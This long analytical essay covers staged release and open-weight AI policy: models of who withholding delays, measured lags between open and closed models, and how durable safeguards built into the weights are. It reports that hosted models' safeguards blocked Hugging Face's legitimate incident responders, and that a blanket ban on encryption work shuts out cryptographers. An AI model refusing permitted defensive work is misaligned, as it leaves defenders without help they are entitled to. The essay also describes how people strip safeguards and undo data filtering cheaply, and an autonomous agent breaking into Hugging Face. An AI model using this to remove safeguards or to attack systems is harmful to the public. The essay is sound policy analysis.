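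These costs create a kind of staging after publication, as cloud companies and large institutions get a working copy before small ones do. Moonshot can't control this staging the way Anthropic controls its own. A well-funded criminal group can get the model running before a hospital does, and others can store the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer chips. Solaiman and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's largest version needs at least 11 of the cheaper chips at its original precision but only eight at half that precision. A simple interface can also let people without technical skill use the model, including malicious ones.

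### What a stage needs to be useful

Each stage has to provide information relevant to the next step. Hosting a model helps a developer prepare to host it more widely, but reveals little about what people will do with the weights. Before publishing the weights, a developer also needs to have skilled testers work with them under tight security and try to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

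Someone also has to be watching, and on a large enough scale. Suppose a harmful use occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations with a hosted model. Reviewers who read *n* conversations at random will miss it altogether with this probability:

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

To get that below 5%, they have to read about 30,000 conversations, or some 2,700 a day for eleven days. Software can screen many of these conversations, but it may miss harms it wasn't designed to detect. With published weights, as with GPT-2, the developer has no conversations to sample.

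Auditors should be free to report bad news about a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Otherwise auditors may worry that the developer will cut them off if they publish unflattering results. A neutral third party would also help keep lobbying from deciding who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and how well a defender lobbies may have little to do with how much it needs protection.

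Before the stage begins, the developer should say what result would stop the next step. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey suggests tying an early period for defenders to milestones such as tested repairs and coverage of important open-source software. For instance, Anthropic could have promised not to release a comparable model until maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws it had reported. In May, they had fixed 14%. Under a rigid promise, a few slow maintainers could hold up the release while rivals caught up, so the developer would also need a date for reviewing the target. Commey would reopen a release decision if a foreign developer published new weights, the cost of running models fell sharply or promised protections failed to appear.

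Finally, the delay has to be long enough, and the time needed depends on the question. Even if maintainers had made all 75 of those repairs in the 45 days after the launch of Project Glasswing, they would have needed about nine more months at that pace to fix the other 455 flaws. Users then have to install the repairs. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in six to 12 months, so they could have done so before many of the flaws were fixed. Extra money for maintainers might have done more good than a longer delay. Whether defenders finish before attackers find another model also depends on how quickly each side can get one.

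### Publicity, leaks and the last step

Critics accused both OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 of using caution as advertising. A company gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell, whether or not the danger is real. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of Grover, praised OpenAI's intentions but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Outsiders can better judge a stage by what the developer committed to beforehand and whether anyone else can check the results.

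Publicity can itself do harm. Howard argued that in technology, showing that something is possible is often harder than building it. An announcement therefore encourages rivals to start work, while defenders without access can do little in response. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a draft announcement of Mythos leaked because of a badly configured publishing system, so Anthropic did not control when the news came out. A developer that can help defenders quietly might do better to delay the publicity too, although that would make it harder for outsiders to question its choice of partners.

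Leaks of the weights are more serious. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, which cut short the stage that was supposed to precede their publication. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with four recipients, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. Anthropic could expand access to 200 organisations with much less risk because none of them received the weights, although they could still share passwords. Any stage in which developers share weights needs a small group of recipients and a plan for leaks.

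Releasing a model in stages gives the developer a better chance of finding a reason not to go further and gives others some time to prepare, but it does not make the last step easier to undo. Publishing GPT-2's full weights after 264 days was as permanent as publishing them on the first day would have been. The earlier releases were permanent too, though the smaller models were less useful to a propagandist. Staging is not worth much if the developer has already promised the weights to customers, who will plan around the date and object if the developer changes its mind. OpenAI left itself more room in August 2019, when it said that it planned to publish the full GPT-2 in a few months but that new findings could change this.

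## Whom withholding delays, and for how long

Withholding a model delays both attackers and people who would use it for defence. A state intelligence agency that cannot download a model may be able to steal it, pay someone else for access or build something similar, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually has none of these options. Much of the disagreement about open weights is about how long each of them would have to wait.

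Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this question mathematically. Commey chose the numbers for illustration, so the model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for recommending a policy.

### Commey's model

A lab has finished an AI model that helps with both attack and defence. It can choose one of four release policies:

1. Controlled access: the lab hosts the model or shares it with approved people, and never publishes the weights.
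2. A defender-first window: selected defenders get the model now, and the lab publishes the weights on a set date.
3. Safeguarded open weights: the lab publishes at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
4. Minimally restricted open weights: the lab publishes at once with few safeguards.

Withholding affects three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute for whatever is withheld. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and use whatever is easy to get, so a public release increases their number. Defenders, such as software maintainers, companies and public bodies, achieve more when many of them take part, because each looks after different software.

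Nobody knows when a substitute will turn up, so Commey treats the date as random. Skilled attackers get one at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait an average of 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05 years. Defenders get one at a rate of 0.70 a year and wait an average of 1.43 years. Skilled attackers might be faster because access is worth more to them, or because they are better at getting around restrictions. At these rates, defenders still get a substitute first 42% of the time.

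Both waits follow an exponential distribution, so someone still waiting has the same chance of finding a substitute in the next month however long they have already waited. If λ is a group's yearly rate of finding a substitute, the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt).

For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits to society over time and subtracts the harm. Harm grows disproportionately as attackers' capabilities pull further ahead of defenders', and opportunistic misuse adds to it. Open release also carries a one-time penalty for being irreversible. In the baseline settings, the penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access, in arbitrary units.

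A single fixed cost is a crude way to represent irreversibility. In the earlier two-period example, hosting was valuable because the lab could find out whether its model was dangerous before deciding to publish. The lab in Commey's model chooses its whole plan at the start and never learns anything, so the analysis understates the value of withholding unless someone adds the value of learning to the fixed cost. But the baseline also favors withholding by giving controlled access no one-time cost, even though a provider could suffer a serious break-in or come under political control.

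### When restriction favours skilled attackers

Commey discounts later access at a rate of 0.35 a year, so access a year from now is worth about 70% as much as access today. At that rate, having the AI model forever is worth 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86, years of access at today's value.

Under restriction, a group loses whatever access it would have had before its substitute arrives. At time *t* it is still waiting with probability e^(−λt), and access at that time has a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Adding this up over all future times gives the average loss:

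∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × e^(−λt) dt = 1 ÷ (λ + ρ)

The access it still has is the rest of the total:

1/ρ − 1/(λ + ρ) = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ))

Under restriction, a group's discounted access rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives skilled attackers more discounted access than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Discounted years of access under restriction | Discounted years lost |
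|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0 | Up to 2.86 |

At the baseline rates, skilled attackers get about 0.18 more discounted years of access than defenders. Opportunistic attackers lose by far the most access. Critics who say withholding barely slows spies and supporters who say it stops amateurs could therefore both be right.

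The 0.18-year advantage is not enough to justify releasing the AI model. Restriction still takes 0.77 discounted years of access from skilled attackers, who might do more damage in that time than defenders could prevent in 0.95. If harm and protection simply add up over time, restriction reduces net harm across these two groups when a year of access for skilled attackers does more than about 1.24 times (0.95 ÷ 0.77) as much harm as a year of access for defenders prevents.

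Commey gives two examples in which release helps attackers more than defenders. In the first, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2 a year. After a year, release has added about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute anyway. In the second, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the AI model is five times as useful to them. Release still adds slightly more to the attackers' expected capability.

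The faster skilled attackers find substitutes, the less restriction achieves. In a simplified version of the model, Commey proves that there is at most one speed at which open release becomes better than controlled access. There may be none, because controlled access can be better even when every spy agency already has an equivalent, if release would enable a great deal of opportunistic misuse. Open release can also be better from the start, even when attackers have no other route, if the benefits of openness are large enough.

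Suppose a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so restriction no longer delays it. On the baseline values, safeguarded release would add 0.26 a year in benefits and 0.21 a year in harm from opportunistic misuse. The one-time loss of 0.38 from irreversibility is equivalent to 0.13 a year at the discount rate. Release would therefore be the better choice only if defenders used the weights to prevent at least 0.08 of harm a year.

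### The race inside a defender-first window

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish putting protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the lab publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute and τ the length of the window in years. The chance of success is:

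∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the lab never published. The bracketed term reduces this chance to account for the publication date.

The baseline μ is 2.5 a year, so the average defender needs almost five months. At that rate, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time, a six-month window about 60%, and an eleven-day window, the interval between the hosted launch of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights, about 7%. An endless window would succeed only 72% of the time, so a lab gains little by extending a window beyond a year.

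If defenders are slower and attackers faster than in the baseline, even a long window can be almost worthless. When defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it would barely help. Helping defenders work faster would do more. If they needed five months, as in the baseline, and attackers still needed three, the same window would succeed 38% of the time.

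In the first 45 days after Project Glasswing launched, maintainers fixed about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If they kept fixing the same share of the remaining flaws every 45 days, μ would be about 1.2, and a one-year window would succeed about half the time. This rough estimate probably understates their speed, since many reports reached them well after the first day.

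The formula describes one typical defender. If 50 organisations each had a 70% chance of meeting the deadline, 15 would miss it on average, and an attacker may need only one of those. The formula also leaves out faulty repairs and leaks from the selected defenders, either of which would make a window less useful.

### Which policy wins

In Commey's baseline, harm outweighs benefits under all four policies, so all their scores are negative. A defender-first window of 1.72 years scores highest at −1.07, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.11, controlled access at −1.46 and minimally restricted weights at −1.96. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommended length.

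Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, including the speeds of attackers and defenders, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

These percentages are not the chances that each policy is right, because Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen by judgment, and nobody has evidence that the real world is equally likely to be anywhere within them. Controlled access comes out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Some of the margins are also tiny. The window comes out best in 642 combinations, but by less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

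Controlled access wins only 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but 38.2% in the highest. The share it wins falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grow. The speed of skilled attackers matters less. Controlled access wins 25.3% of combinations in which they are slowest and 12.9% of those in which they are fastest. Arguments about whether China or a criminal gang will soon have a similar model may therefore concern one of the less important inputs.

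The design favours release in one respect, because it varies the size of the benefits but always assumes that more open policies bring at least as much benefit as less open ones. The policy shares are therefore weaker evidence for a reader who doubts that open weights bring large benefits.

The baseline also assumes that everyone can use the weights as soon as the lab publishes them. When Commey adds a delay between downloading the weights and using them effectively, immediate safeguarded release is better than the window only if defenders get the AI model working sooner than skilled attackers do. That condition is hard to meet for a model as large as Kimi K3, which a small hospital could not run.

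### How far open models trail closed ones

One substitute for a withheld model is a comparable open-weight model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long the wait for one is. It tests an open model, finds the closed model with a similar score, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

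The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Price also matters, especially for opportunistic attackers. At advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

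AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models. In the same simulated attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When the institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

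Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An average score can therefore understate how dangerous a model is when attackers can fail and retry without the target noticing.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither got through the hardest network. These are too few attempts to show that Kimi is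 the better hacker, but they suggest that it is not far behind Mythos 5.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 12 months to catch up. By November, the leading closed models had improved, and two OpenAI models had already completed the hardest network. AISI therefore thinks the lag between open and closed models "has broadly held", even though open models have become much more capable. Martin adds that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

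The measured lag depends heavily on the test. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, it found the model about eight months behind, compared with about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek had less opportunity to prepare for them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of tests for every generation of models. Once the leading models solve nearly everything in an old test, followers can match their scores while remaining behind on newer work.

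Estimates for general ability are similar to AISI's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and notes that the gap resets with each round of releases. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. For cyber tasks alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a figure near the upper end of AISI's range.

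If a comparable open model is an adequate substitute, even a lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the average waits in Commey's baseline. If the open model arrives on a fixed date and nobody finds another route first, defenders who need almost five months on average would finish before it arrives 57% of the time with a four-month lag and 77% with a seven-month lag.

However, these figures compare when models are released, not when people can use them. A skilled attacker may have stolen the closed model long before an open one appears, while a small defender may need months to find the money and staff to run either. Once a substitute is on a public website, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Restriction favours attackers only if they get substitutes faster than defenders, and the lag provides no evidence that they do.

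AISI's simulations also don't show how much damage an open model would do. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so an attack that succeeded there might fail against a real network.

### Theft, resale and distillation

Skilled attackers can steal a model's weights instead of waiting for someone to publish a comparable model. Commey adds up the rates for all the routes open to them. Suppose theft accounts for 0.25 of their total rate of 0.95 a year. A lab that made its weights impossible to steal would reduce that rate to 0.70, the same as the defenders', and remove the attackers' whole advantage in access. Better security can therefore change who waits longest even if the lab's release policy stays the same.

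Theft is the way around withholding most likely to favour attackers. A spy agency that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep the theft secret, so defenders gain nothing. If somebody posts the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, both defenders and opportunistic attackers can get them.

Other people get around a provider's eligibility rules by buying hosted access through a middleman. This gives them less than theft would, because if the provider notices, it can still block their requests and close the account.

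Distillation, or training a model on a hosted model's answers, takes more work because it requires a capable starting model and a lot of computing power. A small criminal gang is therefore unlikely to try it. But if a large developer distills the model and publishes the resulting weights, anyone can download them, including the gang, so withholding the original weights may delay everyone for less time.

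A distilled copy may be weaker than the original at some tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. If a hosted model refuses to write working exploits, a developer who copies its answers has few examples to learn from, so the provider's safeguards also protect people from the copy. The test results can't establish this, because Kimi K3's developer could have put little effort into that skill. Any such protection may also be brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 a few months later, though on different tests.

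Distillation makes the measured lag harder to interpret. A lab that offers its best model to fewer customers may also slow its rivals if open models stay close behind because their developers learn from hosted ones, but not if those developers keep up through good research. A lab deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know which explanation accounts for more of the catching up, and it cannot work this out from the dates alone.

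### When Hugging Face's defenders needed a model

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's computers. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of them, then stole credentials and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

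The company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. They had to submit the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours the work that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company.

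OpenAI later linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests of models' hacking skills. According to Commey, OpenAI's August investigation found that the main cause was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The public had no access to that model, so withholding it did not protect Hugging Face. Commey cautions against concluding from the case that publishing weights would have prevented the attack, or that ordinary hosted access caused it.

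The incident matters for Commey's model because it shows that a defender can have an account with the best AI companies and still not get help when it needs it, so its effective wait may be longer than its formal one. Such blocks could become more common. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. A rule without exceptions would also shut out cryptographers, who look for weaknesses so that others can replace a faulty method before attackers exploit it.

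One incident cannot show how often this happens. Hugging Face did not name the providers, say how many requests they blocked or find out how long an exemption would have taken. It also did not repeat the analysis with an unblocked hosted model, which might have been even faster. Its business depends on open models, so it had an interest in the lesson it drew, although it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

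As with the hospital's reserve model, the defenders did not need the most capable system. GLM-5.2 was good enough, though it trailed the best closed models on AISI's tests. Hugging Face also had the staff and computers to run it, which many defenders lack.

Commey suggests two ways to prepare for such emergencies. Operators of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on their own machines, which would not necessarily require its developer to publish the weights. Providers could also offer identified responders an emergency mode that blocks fewer requests, keeps detailed records and has its use reviewed later. This mode would suit organisations without their own hardware, but they would have to send sensitive data to the provider, and an attacker who stole a responder's login could also use the mode.

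### The data that would settle the dispute

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in Commey's model, though some would be fairly easy to collect. Providers could submit records of real attacks to hosted models, count how many requests the safeguards block, and time how long a genuine responder needs to get an exemption. They could also give the same records to a team with an open model and compare the results. This would show whether Hugging Face's experience was typical.

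Labs that run defender-first programmes could measure μ by recording when each organisation got access, when it had a working repair and when users installed the repair. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to defenders. It could gather the same dates nationally, though the announcement included no repair times.

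To estimate the value of broad access, researchers would need to measure what the newly admitted defenders contribute. Ten thousand more people with a model add little protection if they all scan the same popular software, but a lot if they repair neglected programs that no selected partner would have checked.

Data on attackers will be much harder to get. Investigators could record which AI model an attacker used, how they got it, and how long a comparable hosted model had been available. But Hugging Face could not initially tell which model had attacked it, and the most skilled attackers are least likely to leave such evidence. Estimates based on known attacks will therefore tend to miss the people who find substitutes fastest.

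Opportunistic attackers are easier to observe because there are more of them and they make more mistakes. Researchers could compare the number and severity of amateur attacks before and after a major open release, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. They would have to separate the effect of the release from the effects of other new models and improving defences, perhaps by tracing which attacks used the released weights.

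If skilled attackers usually had a comparable model within weeks while maintainers needed most of a year to repair their software, giving defenders access first would achieve little, and labs would do better to spend money on repairs. If many serious attacks came from people who started only when they could download a capable model, withholding would protect the public even if every major intelligence agency already had a copy.

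## Whether safeguards in the weights can replace recall

A developer that cannot recall a model might still be able to make it safe for others to have. If a model could not help with a biological attack no matter how anyone altered it, its developer would have much less reason to recall it. Such a safeguard would have to survive attempts to remove it, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further.

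A safeguard in the weights also protects only against harms that the developer thought of before release, while recall can address harms discovered later. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update for sycophancy even though none of its launch tests had measured it.

### Refusal, unlearning and filtered data

How long a safeguard lasts depends largely on whether developers add it during pretraining or post-training, the two main stages of building a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use much less data to teach it to follow instructions and behave well.

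Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

Unlearning also happens after pretraining, but it is meant to suppress what the model knows about a subject. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo current methods within minutes. This is probably because the methods mostly hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back.

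Developers can filter out documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns the material. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this one of the most durable defences. But developers have to choose what to leave out before they know what the model will be able to do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that they may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

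A publisher can also supply a separate classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, about a week before the planned release. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time for safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the high standard for release by writing, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could never retire the model once it was published.

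OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

The company therefore asked two questions about the larger model before releasing it:

1. Could an attacker retrain it to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity? In biology, High means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats.
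2. Would its release significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

OpenAI published after answering no to both questions. In effect, its rule set a limit on how dangerous the worst altered version could be and added a check on marginal risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking, and kept all of them private. The first version refused almost nothing and kept its general ability.

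On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology beat OpenAI's human expert baseline. Testing only the released model would have shown how often it refused but almost nothing about what it could do.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

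In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the most capable open model. For one test, experts wrote up laboratory procedures that they had used but that nobody could find online, then added mistakes for the models to diagnose. Both the original and altered gpt-oss were clearly better at this than the other open models. So the release added some capability, although an existing open model came close on most tests.

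The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues gave this extra training only to their own model, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open models. This strengthens OpenAI's answer to the second question, because gpt-oss probably added even less than the scores suggest. For the first question, the risk is underestimating gpt-oss itself. The team used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and some scores were uncertain by several points. They also warn that risk can build up over a series of releases.

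Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, without external oversight, and measured the model against a standard that changes over time. OpenAI did ask outside experts to review its method, and it adopted some of their recommendations, but this was not oversight because OpenAI could reject the others, and did. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests, so OpenAI gave the public better evidence than they did.

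### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. The halving made little visible difference, apparently because a model can learn most of a subject from half as much text. OpenAI had not made that cut for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about as well on biology once Wallace and colleagues had trained both to stop refusing.

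*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried a much more thorough filter. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and measured their knowledge of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

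In the full filter, software first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small AI model then classifies those documents to determine which to remove. This screening took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In the main phase of pretraining, the team skipped the second step and removed everything the software had flagged, about 8.4% of all documents. This also removed many harmless documents, but the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats about the omitted biology.

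The team then trained the filtered models on the omitted subject, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. The filter's effect also survived ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, while a leading post-training safeguard quickly stopped working. Businesses that adapt a filtered model to their own documents are therefore less likely to remove its safeguard by accident.

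However, filtering does little to stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. An AI system that can search the internet may therefore find and use what its developer left out of the training data. The team suggests this adds little danger when a person could run the same search, though a more capable model might still help that person understand and apply the results. Combining filtering with a post-training safeguard protected against supplied passages, but no combination withstood both a supplied passage and further training.

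The models were also small and not very capable, and the team tested only knowledge of biology. Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because a model needs no specialised facts for that.

### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of their models' training data, is not much training in absolute terms. They hoped that data would be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

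Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. Their own experiments used protein language models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave, of up to 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, and left their other abilities almost unchanged. But further training on the omitted proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 in the largest model and, at the same prices, about $15 in a model roughly a fifth of that size.

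These figures leave out the cost of data, because the team already had the proteins it had removed. They also leave out skill, which some attackers lack. Even so, they show that a safeguard can be ten times as durable as its rivals and still be cheap to undo.

A newer method makes filtering harder to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also used some of the removed documents to push the model away from learning medicine. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model could.

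| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the retraining needed to restore the knowledge by about 20 in the largest model, and this factor grew with model size. If that trend continued in models hundreds of times larger, it could become a serious obstacle, but nobody can safely extrapolate that far from four small models. The 2.09 million tokens of retraining are still only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, so suppressing knowledge of dangerous viruses might also make a model less useful for vaccine research.

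These token counts are not directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialised facts, which probably take more training to learn. A regulator that wanted a minimum standard of durability would first have to choose a test.

Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this yields two models, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it. A developer could publish the reduced model and host the complete one, keeping the power to withdraw it.

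All these methods make restoring a capability more expensive for the first person who does it, but that person can share the result. Suppose 1,000 people could each restore it, and each independently has a 0.3% chance of doing so and posting the altered weights. The chance that at least one does is about 95%, and after that everyone else only needs to download them. A cost of $100 or even $100,000 may deter most individuals but not prevent the capability from becoming widely available for long.

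### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a related method to a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI would accelerate hacking. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the safeguards in the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American government tests.

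On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, although Constantin reports that Moonshot places it behind the best closed models. The cuts did achieve Moonshot's stated aim on this test, because they lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open rival to below it.

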